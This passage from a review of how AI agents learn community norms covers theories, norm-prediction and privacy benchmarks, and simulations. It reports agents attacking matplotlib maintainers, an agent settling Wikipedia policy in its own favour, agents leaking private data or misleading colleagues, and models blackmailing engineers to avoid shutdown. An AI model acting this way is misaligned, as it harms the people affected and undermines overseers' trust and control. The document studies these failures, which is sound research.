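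In social situations, people implicitly ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in that situation. Leibo and colleagues accept that people sometimes list their options and choose the one with the best expected result. They regard this way of deciding as another norm, which economists and managers learn because their colleagues would criticise them for deciding any other way.

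Sanctions are as important in Leibo and colleagues' theory as in Hadfield and Weingast's, but here they work mainly as information, making some continuations more likely and others less so. If you tell a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears it and suffers no penalty, but your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers and may criticise the next one for the same thing. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers pick up a group's norms by observing its sanctions.

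In Hadfield and Weingast's model, each buyer has to predict what the other will do and know that the other is making the same prediction about her. The theory Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2024 requires less understanding of other minds. They argued that people can usually recognise a breach by comparing it with a general picture of the norm, without thinking about what anyone else believes. Reasoning about others' beliefs takes more effort, and people save it for unfamiliar situations with high stakes, according to the theory.

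As evidence that people can act well without calculating, Leibo and colleagues cite research on bow makers among the Hadza people. Expert makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in their designs, and most of those studied justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The Hadza nevertheless get most of their meat by hunting with these bows. This is good evidence that people can follow an effective tradition without knowing why it works. It is weaker evidence about norms, because a bow maker has nothing to gain from making a worse bow. Calculation should matter most when someone does have something to gain from breaking a norm, like the contributor who is tempted to skip the tests.

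Leibo and colleagues' main argument against theories like Hadfield and Weingast's is that their own theory is simpler. A rational choice theory assumes that people maximise something, and a researcher has to put numbers on what they want. Small changes to those numbers can reverse the result, as they would in the example of the seller. Pattern completion doesn't need such numbers, but it can still produce calculating behaviour, since a network that has learned from business writing will complete a prompt about maximising profit with profitable actions.

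But this flexibility is also a weakness, because a theory that can account for both calculating and uncalculating people predicts little until someone specifies what the network has learned and which question it is answering. In place of numbers, the theory relies on an enormous amount of training data, which is harder to inspect. It also starts with adults who already have a culture, and Leibo and colleagues concede that it explains less about where culture came from. Hadfield and Weingast do explain how a group without shared rules might acquire them.

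Pattern completion might be a good theory of AI agents even if it is a poor theory of people, because language models produce text by completing patterns. Leibo and colleagues expect such models to fail mainly by forgetting their assigned role. However, developers usually train today's agents further by rewarding them for completing tasks, which gives the agents an incentive to act more like the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

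### What an agent has to represent

An agent also needs to store norms and retrieve the right ones at the right moment. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) worked out what this involves, mostly for robots. Their definition of a norm resembles Bicchieri's, except that enough members of the community must actually follow the rule and demand that others follow it. Unlike Leibo and colleagues, they do not include sanctions in the definition, so a rule that everyone has always followed is still a norm even if nobody has ever needed to enforce it.

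The agent must know whether a norm requires, forbids or merely permits an action. It also needs an estimate of how many people follow the norm and how strongly they demand it, since "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". Malle and colleagues suggest a scale on which 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. When two norms conflict, the agent can use the scale to decide which breach would be less serious. Unlike sanction regret, the scale distinguishes serious breaches from minor ones. Hiding malicious code would be close to 0, and sending an early reminder only a little below 0.5.

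One proposal is to represent how widely people follow a norm by the uncertainty around its place on the scale. This works badly for norms that people preach but don't practise. In some projects, everyone agrees that contributors should review one another's patches, but few do. An agent should record the clear demand and the low compliance separately.

Knowing which norms apply in a given setting is harder. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday settings such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to just one setting. An agent can't check every possible action against every norm it knows, because there would be too many comparisons. It could first identify the setting and then recall only the norms that belong there. Alternatively, particular features could trigger norms directly, as the sight of someone else's phone might trigger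 the norm against touching it. At matplotlib, the label "good first issue" should have triggered a norm in this way. If the agent's goal matches none of its duties in the setting, it should ask someone before continuing.

In 2019 this kind of recognition was largely beyond machines. Language models now do it routinely when the setting is described in text. They also seem to answer another of the paper's objections, that systems trained by imitation or reward learn only how to behave. A robot on a beach might see many people eating ice cream and many people queueing for it. Only the queueing is a norm, but a robot that just copies common behaviour can't tell the difference, explain what it is doing, or notice when two norms conflict. A language model can do all three in conversation.

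A model's statements about a norm may nevertheless have little to do with why it acted. Leibo and colleagues point out that humans have the same problem. After surgery to disconnect a patient's brain hemispheres, the verbal hemisphere will confidently invent a reason for an action that the other hemisphere started. To find out whether a norm guides an agent, a developer should therefore change the norm and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

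Malle and colleagues recommend giving an agent an initial set of norms and letting it revise them through instruction, observation and advice. This is practical for a robot in one nursing home, where researchers can study the residents' expectations beforehand, but less so for an agent that might write to any community on the internet.

### How to tell the theories apart

Hadfield and Weingast's theory and Leibo and colleagues' theory often predict the same behaviour, because in most situations the usual action also avoids penalties. To test which theory better describes a language model, a researcher would have to change the penalties without changing the precedents, or the reverse.

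| Change | An agent that weighs sanctions | An agent that completes patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of getting caught falls from 50% to 10% | Starts breaking the rule | Keeps following it |
| The agent's persona changes from polite newcomer to embattled genius, with the same penalties | Behaves as before | Behaves as such a person would |
| The group stops punishing breaches, but members still follow the rule | Drops the rule if breaking it pays | Follows the members' example |
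| The group adopts a rule that contradicts a common habit and enforces it strictly | Follows the new rule once it learns of the penalty | May slip back into the habit |

Leibo and colleagues propose that people hold a newly learned rule as an explicit memory, which becomes an automatic habit with enough repetition. When a rule and a habit conflict, people usually follow the habit. They see a parallel in language models, where training that changes the model itself affects behaviour more reliably than an instruction in the prompt. The last prediction is that, if they are right, agents will follow a project's contribution guide less reliably when it asks for something unusual.

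The test in the top row is hard to run well. Telling a model that nobody will check its work lowers the chance of being caught that it should expect, but in stories such a statement also often precedes cheating. A model that then cheats might be responding to the lower risk or just continuing the story. It would be better to keep the wording of the instructions the same and let the agent learn its chance of being caught through repeated experience.

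The matplotlib incident fits both theories. MJ Rathbun's attack matched the combative persona in its soul file, but an agent that weighed sanctions would also have expected little punishment for publishing it.

The theories also suggest different remedies. If contributors' agents skip a project's tests, the project could run spot checks, which would deter an agent that weighs sanctions once the chance of getting caught passed 20%. Spot checks would have less effect on an agent that completes patterns, except by giving it examples of what the project criticises. That agent would probably learn more from a public record of good contributions and of maintainers' objections to bad ones. Since today's agents are trained through both imitation and reward, a project may need both spot checks and a public record.

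*I Know I Should*, the summary of a symposium on norms in biology and AI, describes human competence with norms as sensing what one ought to do and caring enough to do it. It leaves open whether this competence comes from general learning or from mechanisms dedicated to norms, and whether current AI architectures can acquire it. If people have a dedicated mechanism for caring about norms, a model could learn every pattern in human writing and still lack that mechanism.

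## How much can training in advance teach an agent about norms?

Language models have learned much of what people write about manners, and they can predict how Americans will judge everyday behaviour better than almost any individual American can. They are much worse at predicting how those judgements differ between societies. An agent can also state a norm correctly and break it a few steps later, so developers try to teach models to act on good principles as well as recognise them, with mixed results.

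### What models already know about everyday behaviour

Early attempts to teach machines everyday norms relied on data that people produced for the purpose. In 2020, Social Chemistry 101 collected people's judgements of ordinary situations. A year later, the Delphi system learned from such judgements to give moral verdicts on situations users typed in. Today's general-purpose models do well without this special training.

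Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They asked 555 Americans to rate 50 scenarios each, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of every scenario. The model's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. Every participant had a larger average error. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the average ratings than at least 98% of participants.

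This comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the people gave their own opinions, so someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate. Several of the same researchers dealt with this problem in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, where 320 people also had to estimate what others would say. Six models still clearly beat the average person.

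The models tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates improves accuracy very little. For example, people rated mumbling in a cinema at 4.0, perhaps because it is the considerate way to talk there, but all four models that Strimling and colleagues tested put it below 2. People's errors differ and largely cancel out when averaged, and the best estimates came from combining people's estimates with the models'. An agent that is unsure about a norm should therefore gain more from asking a few people than from consulting a second model.

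These studies measure what people expect of one another, but people may expect something different of a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used a game in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. People rated the same division as slightly less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person did, especially if the division was stingy. Matplotlib's rule makes a much larger distinction between people and machines, since it excludes good patches if no person can explain them.

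Ratings of acceptability also leave out sanctions, which are the other half of normative competence. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier alignment work for concentrating on what is acceptable and neglecting who will enforce a norm, and how. A model could correctly rate early reminders as slightly rude but fail to predict that one particular maintainer blocks people for them.

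### Differences between places and over time

The impressive results all come from the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average rating.

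Within a single society, the models were good at telling acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also much worse at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

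The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary activities such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If that is right, models are most likely to miss the norms that nobody thinks worth writing down. Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced the differences in either English or Arabic.

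The survey's samples were not representative, and about 70% of the respondents were students. This probably doesn't explain the models' errors, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 about students in particular barely improved its accuracy. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than GPT-5, though other newer models may do better.

An appendix to the study tests whether models can predict how norms have changed. The researchers compared the survey with one from 2000 to 2003 that covered 26 of the same societies and 120 of the same scenarios. They asked each model to estimate ratings for today and for twenty years ago, then checked whether it got the direction of change right. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 65%. GPT-5 scored 52%, Claude Opus 4.6 50% and GPT-5.4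 46%. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the measured change may not be real, but the results give little evidence that the models can predict which norms have changed.

Advance training is likely to teach a model even less about the norms of a software project with a dozen maintainers than about those of a whole country, because the project produces far less text about itself.

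### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Privacy is convenient for testing whether agents follow the norms they can state, because researchers can ask a model whether it should pass on some information, give it a task that could lead it to do so, and then search its output for that information.

Most of these tests use *contextual integrity*, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is acceptable if the norms of its setting allow it, so no information is private or public in itself. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow that must all fit the norms: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (the "transmission principle").

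Suppose a contributor privately emails a maintainer that she is in hospital and will finish her fix in March. When the maintainer's agent posts an update on the project's public page, it can say that the fix will arrive in March, but it shouldn't say that she is in hospital, although both facts come from the same email. Mentioning the hospital would reveal health information she shared in confidence to people she didn't choose to tell. If she had asked the maintainer to tell her closest colleagues, the agent could have told them.

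Models are good at judging whether sharing information is appropriate when someone asks them directly, but they often share it inappropriately when they carry out a task. Wang and Zhang's *MPCI-Bench* (2026) pairs each of 1,026 images with two stories, one in which sharing the image is appropriate and one in which it isn't. For example, a photographer might send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archive, or to an employer who is screening that person for a job. GPT-5 judged about 90% of the cases correctly, and its scores imply that it approved roughly 16% of the inappropriate transfers. When it had to complete the task itself, it leaked the image or its contents in 57% of the inappropriate cases. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, judged equally well but leaked in 92%. *IDP-Bench* (2026) notes that a 2024 study, PrivacyLens, had already found that models often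 behave differently when they act than when they answer questions.

Agents that work across a user's email, calendar and to-do list have similar trouble. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks, and 12 of the agents leaked something in more than half of the tasks. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all twelve, including errands involving the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. Claude Opus 4.7 was still the most careful agent in the main test, leaking in 14% of the tasks it attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best at including the information the tasks called for, leaked in 98%. Goel and Gurevych found their tasks by searching for ones that made other agents leak, so the figures are useful for comparing agents but not for estimating how often they leak in everyday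 use.

Goel and Gurevych reduced leaks by prompting three models to list the recipient, and the norms appropriate to that recipient, before writing anything. Leaks fell from 52% to 16% of attempted tasks, and the models also became better at including what the recipient needed. Wang and Zhang got a similar result with a prompt that asked about privacy norms before the model acted. It cut one model's leaks from 82% to 30%, while appropriate sharing fell only from 97% to 92%. These models had evidently learned the norm but failed to retrieve it when it was needed, which is the problem that Malle and colleagues described for robots. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments detected the correct norm in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios.

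An agent that recalls a norm does not always follow it. *AgentTell* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that wrote in their notes that they would not share a fact about the user, but often revealed it by what they clicked. One noted that it would not tell a new website about the user's subscription, then opened the help page for subscribers to that plan.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies what happens when norms conflict. In its simulated company, agents divide up work for their users in a workplace chat. Either Alice or Carol has to take a task with Bob. Both have confided in messages to other colleagues that they want to avoid him because of harassment, and their agents can read these messages. Another agent keeps asking anyone who refuses the task for "the actual obstacle". Alice's agent can accept the task, tell the truth, mislead the others or refuse to explain.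 If it refuses to explain, the work may remain unassigned.

At the start, the agents usually reasoned correctly about what to keep private. With a moderately worded instruction to protect confidences, 41 of 140 nevertheless revealed that Bob was the problem, mostly in a channel that Bob reads. Before posting, they tended to check that a message did not mention his name, but not whether readers could guess whom it meant. Taraz and colleagues also varied the instruction:

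| Instruction to keep confidences | Revealed that Bob was the problem | Made a false claim | Misled others using only true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The strong instruction almost eliminated the leaks, but many agents protected the secret by misleading their colleagues. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf did not reduce the false claims. Under the moderate instruction, 20 agents recognised in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then talked themselves out of the doubt. These results come from a single, deliberately difficult scenario, so they can't show how often agents mislead people at work.

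In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula, these 20 agents had a good estimate of which norm applied, p(n), but set the cost of breaking it, C(n), too low. A reminder to think about norms helps an agent that has forgotten them, but it may do little for one that remembers them and finds a reason to make an exception.

Other agents can weaken a norm too. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to treat private facts as shareable after seeing peers disclose such facts. Leibo and colleagues' theory of pattern completion would predict this. An agent that passes a privacy test on its own may therefore fail in a group where others disclose private facts.

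### Teaching principles

Developers try to make models act well through further training, and some now base that training on long public documents about how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss the constitution, a 20,000-word description of the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it when training Claude on examples and when rewarding good behaviour. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the document directly shapes what Claude does but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

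A document of twenty thousand words could not hold the contribution guides of a few dozen software projects, so it can help an agent in a particular community only through principles general enough to apply there. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether training on principles carries over to situations the training did not include.

Examples alone are ambiguous about which norm a model should learn. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which it declines to send a volunteer maintainer a third reminder. The model might learn never to send more than two messages, or it might learn to respect volunteers' time. To address this problem, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train the model on many artificial documents that discuss its principles, then on the examples. They found that two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on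 which principles the documents discussed. In the reminder case, the developer could include documents explaining that the model declines in order to respect volunteers' time.

In fictional dilemmas, AI models from across the industry sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing engineers who planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to correct this behaviour. Training a Claude model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better, and reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The researchers suspect that this works because giving advice teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories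 about AIs that behave well, cut the misbehaviour by more than two-thirds, although this material was unrelated to the test scenario.

This is encouraging evidence about compliance but weaker evidence about competence, because almost every community forbids blackmail and a model needs no local knowledge to recognise it as wrong. A model that had fully learned not to blackmail people could still send a reminder too early or take a task that a project had reserved for beginners.

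Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalise better than drilling it on cases, but a developer can't assume that either kind of training will hold in an unfamiliar setting. For example, an OpenClaw agent whose soul file calls it a "scientific programming God" may already be outside the contexts in which its developer shaped its character.

### Working out a norm by reasoning

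An agent that has never seen a community's rules might work some of them out. One method people use is *universalisation*, which means asking "what if everybody did that?" The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues have found that some children's moral judgements already fit its logic. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project in which Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, plan to test how reliably AI agents reason about rules and agreements.

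The method is useful when an action does little harm if one person does it but a lot if many do. A maintainer may need 30 seconds to read a reminder, so one more a day hardly matters. If 300 contributors' agents each sent one a day, the maintainer would spend two and a half hours a day reading them. This is a realistic concern for AI agents, because thousands of copies of the same model may face the same choice and make the same decision.

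The answer, however, depends on how the agent describes what it is doing. MJ Rathbun could have asked what would happen if everybody judged code on its merits, and concluded that matplotlib was in the wrong. If it had asked what would happen if everybody sent volunteers machine-written patches to review, it would probably have withdrawn its own. An agent also can't discover silly rules through universalisation. If every member of Bicchieri's motorcycle club left the red bandanna at home, the only bad result would be that the members were offended.

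*Contractualism* ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to. An agent that finds a task labelled for beginners could consider what each party wants. Its user wants the bug fixed, the maintainers want someone to learn from fixing it, and newcomers want a way into the project. They could probably all agree that the agent should wait a month and take the task only if nobody else has. The agent should consider everyone affected, because two agents that bargain only with each other can make a deal at other people's expense, as the members of a cartel do. The Centre for Human Progress lists such collusion among the risks that its project will study.

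The agent has to imagine this agreement, and it can make the same errors in guessing what people would accept as it does in estimating their norms. It may also reason inconsistently. The Centre reports that Tennant and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the same moral considerations in different orders, and the models changed their judgement in up to 22% of cases. The order of comments in a long discussion thread is often accidental. An agent with this weakness might respect a maintainer's objection when it appears below the user's request and override it when it appears above, and neither the maintainer nor the user could predict which it would do.

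### Can a fixed document keep up?

Hadfield doubts that any document can align an agent, however well a model learns it. Constitutions use broad terms such as "due process" so they can survive decades of change. These terms get a definite meaning only through institutions that settle disputes, with rules about what counts as evidence, who may argue a case and how judges who disagree reach a decision. Training a model on a constitution gives it the text but not these institutions. Hadfield sees normative reasoning as predicting how a community will classify an action, and deducing an answer from principles is at most one part of that.

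TomWikiAssist illustrates the difficulty. It assumed that Wikipedia's policies on civility and harassment protected machines. The community had not decided whether they did, so TomWikiAssist settled the question in its own favor.

Supporters of written principles can reply that a document can help an agent follow local norms without containing them. It could require the agent to read a community's rules before acting there, to disclose that it is an AI, and to accept a refusal from the people who run the community. Those principles apply to both matplotlib and Wikipedia, and they remain valid when either community changes its rules. They would probably have prevented most of the trouble in both cases, where the relevant rules were public. Experiments by Li and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model can apply principles of this kind beyond the examples it trained on.

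This reply is convincing for communities that publish their rules and have someone with clear authority to interpret them. It is weaker where the rules are unwritten or members disagree about who is in charge. Hadfield also wants agents to have a general ability rather than a list of norms, but she expects this ability to come from paying attention to what a group punishes. In a small project with no contribution guide, even an agent with excellent principles would have to rely mostly on how the maintainers treated the last few contributors.

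## Can an agent learn a community's norms by watching and taking part?

Agents can learn some norms by watching and taking part. In simulated worlds, agents designed for the purpose have worked out a group's rules from how its members behave and what they punish. Agents built on language models have also learned simple rules. But in the most demanding test so far, the language-model agents copied members' personal habits along with the group's rules, which suggests that they imitate well but are poor at telling which behaviors a group enforces.

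### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Suppose an agent joins a software project that has no contribution guide. It initially assigns a 10% probability to there being a rule that each patch's title must name the part of the program it changes. It then reads ten patches by ten different members, and all ten titles name the part. If the rule exists, each member should have about a 95% chance of complying. If it doesn't, perhaps 70% would do the same out of habit. Ten such titles are therefore about 21 times as likely if the rule exists (0.95¹⁰ ÷ 0.70¹⁰). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability based on evidence, raises the agent's belief from 10% to about 70%.

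Next, a newcomer leaves the part out of a title and a maintainer objects. The chance of an objection is 50% if the rule exists and 2% if it doesn't, so the agent's belief that the rule exists rises to about 98%. The objection is slightly stronger evidence than all ten titles together.

Compliance is weak evidence of a rule when people would behave that way anyway. If 94% of contributors would name the part without any rule, the ten titles would raise the agent's belief in the rule only from 10% to 11%. Behaviour that takes effort is much stronger evidence. If only 20% of contributors would write a test for their patch without a rule, two patches with tests would raise the agent's belief in such a rule from 10% to more than 70%.

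Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that reason in this way. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of rules and otherwise pursue their own interests, so it suspects a rule when it sees them act against those interests. The agents collect apples in a simulated world. The apples regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, but cleaning the river does not itself yield apples. Three experienced agents followed five rules. One forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted, and another required farmers to give the cleaners apples in return.

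A fourth agent, which knew none of these rules, watched for 300 steps. It had a list of 68 candidate rules that the researchers had generated from templates. For each candidate, it calculated how the other agents would plan their moves if the rule existed, compared this with what they did, and revised its belief that the rule existed.

The learner learned most of the five rules within the 300 steps, whereas earlier reinforcement learning methods had needed millions. The exception was the rule about paying cleaners, which it held with only about 40% confidence. A farmer had to run after a cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the learner took the missed payments as evidence that there was no such rule.

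The learner mainly erred by accepting too many rules. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so the learner had never seen anyone move under those conditions. An agent could similarly notice that nobody submits patches to a project in the last week of December and conclude that the project forbids it. The learner also accepted several versions of the same rule with different thresholds. It updated its confidence in each version separately, so strong evidence for one did not lower its confidence in the others.

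Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules survive when a group's members change. Agents "died" after a fixed time, and newcomers who did not know the rules replaced them. A prohibition that applied to everyone survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations that applied to one role disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. An agent that took over as a software project's only release manager could likewise learn very little about the job's unwritten duties from watching other people.

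None of these experiments involved punishment. The researchers gave every agent a built-in aversion to breaking any rule it believed in, so the results concern how an agent learns the rules, not why it would follow them. Having a list of candidate rules also helped the agents considerably. A real community could have almost any rule, and an agent has to think of a rule before it can test it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the candidates and their starting probabilities. This seems promising for common norms, but a model is unlikely to generate the rule that a motorcycle club's members must wear red bandannas until it has observed several of them wearing one.

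### Learning from public punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that need no list of candidate norms. Each agent has a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what is happening in a given scene. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion when one agent could have punished another and whether it did. An action counts as a breach only because the group has tended to punish similar actions.

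An agent also gets a small reward for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it predicts that the group would not.

In one of the researchers' two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best if they all plant the same one. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, while none prefers blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. Agents punish one another with a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target.

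Groups of these agents were better than ordinary learners at settling on one colour and earned more, even after losses from punishment. They punished no less than the ordinary learners, so the improvement must have come from punishing different behaviour. The researchers describe a bandwagon effect in which a few agents happen to punish red planting early on, the others learn to expect this and join in, and planting red becomes a breach. Some groups settled on blue, the colour that nobody preferred. An agent that learns norms purely from punishment will therefore learn a norm that benefits no one just as readily as it learns a useful one.

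In the second game, which was about cleaning up pollution, agents with the full public record of punishments did better than agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, though the latter still beat ordinary learners. A project's archive of rejected patches, with the maintainers' comments, is a similar public record. But an agent can't learn from a private email telling a contributor off unless it was the recipient.

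The agents also tended to forget what they had learned. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, because otherwise the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell back. They suggest that once everyone obeys a rule, nobody is punished for breaking it, so the classifier receives no more examples and forgets the rule. An agent that learned a project's norms from the past few months of arguments could have a similar problem, since it would see no arguments about the rules that every contributor obeys.

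People also learn from punishment, including how to punish. *Metanorms*, the informal rules about how to enforce other rules, vary widely between societies. For example, a metanorm may determine whether an ordinary member can criticise a newcomer or should leave that to a maintainer. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people can infer a general rule of enforcement from watching others respond to some breaches, and then apply it to new kinds of breaches.

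### What silly rules are good for

An agent that learns by observation has to decide how to treat rules that seem to have no purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips. The hunters used nine of them and killed most of their game with a shotgun.

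A machine that watched the Awá to learn what makes an arrow work would probably leave out most of these practices. But when one man made his arrows longer than usual, with brightly coloured feathers, the others mocked him. He also did not socialise with the rest of the village. The mockery is the best evidence that the practices are norms and not just habits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members find out at little risk whether a group enforces its rules. In their model, bystanders may or may not enforce the rules when members interact. When an important rule is at stake, a member gains 1 if the bystander is willing to punish a breach and loses 1 if not. Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers, but nobody knows the true share, and serious disputes are too rare to reveal it quickly. Silly rules give members extra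 chances to see who is willing to punish, with nothing at stake. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten tests of enforcement for each one that involves an important rule.

The researchers simulated groups of 100 members in three situations. In each, members left if they came to believe that staying no longer paid.

| Situation | True share of punishers | What members believe at the start | Effect of having many silly rules |
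|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | About 60%, with confidence | A cost with no benefit, and groups collapse if showing willingness to punish is expensive |
| False alarm | 60% | About 60%, but very unsure | More groups survive |
| Real decline | 40% | About 60%, but very unsure | Groups break up sooner, which is better for their members |

In the false-alarm scenario, about 75% of the groups with the most silly rules survived after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. The benefit depends on silly rules being easy to enforce and on the assumption that the same people enforce every rule. If maintainers send back patches over the wording of a title, an agent can infer that somebody reads patches closely and would probably notice missing tests. The inference fails if one member objects to titles and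 nobody checks the tests.

Arbitrary rules may also give agents practice in obeying and enforcing useful ones. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that a taboo on a harmless food helped simulated agents learn to obey and enforce a taboo on a poisonous one. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, describes eight agents at a time gathering 24 types of berry, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after 100 steps, and each berry the agent ate from then on was worth 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it could not easily tell which had caused the harm.

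Some groups had no taboos, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that ate a taboo berry appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent gained 15 points for punishing one that had eaten a taboo berry and lost 20 for punishing an innocent one. The punished agent lost 35 points in either case.

The groups without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. The groups with one taboo did, and those with two learned better. Later in training, the groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many types were forbidden. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with two did. A likely reason is that chasing and punishing an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it has eaten, so the extra taboo gave the agents more practice.

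The published paper reports that the extra taboo also raised the group's overall reward. In the earlier version, this gain appeared only in the middle of training, because punishing harmless behaviour reduces reward and the agents eventually no longer needed the practice. The experiment covers only part of a newcomer's problem. The change of colour exposed every breach, so the agents learned to obey and enforce rules that the researchers had supplied, whereas a newcomer to a software project must first discover which behaviour is forbidden.

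Both studies suggest that an agent should treat silly rules as real rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that it should still distinguish them from important ones. Silly rules can vary between groups for no reason, so an agent should expect some in any new community but not assume any particular one. When it can't follow every rule, it should break the silly ones first. For example, an agent with ten minutes to submit an urgent security fix should run the tests, even if it risks a badly worded title.

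An outsider can't always tell which rules are silly. Köster and colleagues' earlier version describes how some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who do this usually can't explain it except as a tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. An agent that dropped every rule it couldn't explain would eventually drop a rule that protects people, as this one does.

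### Working out whom a group obeys

A group may also have official rules that nobody follows. A contribution guide may be years out of date, or a founder may still issue instructions that the current maintainers ignore. An agent that trusts such a source will get into trouble with the people it is trying to please.

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Normative Modules* with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent joined an imaginary village called Skymeadow with instructions to be a good citizen. In every round the villagers harvested fruit, and one or more chieftains announced which fruit to pick. The researchers had programmed the villagers either to all obey the same chieftain or, where there was only one, to ignore that chieftain. The villagers criticised anyone who did otherwise. In game theory, a chieftain whom everyone obeys provides a *correlated equilibrium*,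 a shared signal that no one gains by ignoring as long as the others follow it.

Some of the agents had a "normative module", an extra component that helped them learn and apply norms. Before the agent acted, the module assessed whether the community would criticise the action, and whether each chieftain would. It gave each chieftain a weight, and lowered the weight of those whose views didn't match the community's. For example, if two chieftains start with equal weights and the module halves a chieftain's weight after each mistake, a chieftain who is always right will have 89% of the total weight once the other has been wrong three times.

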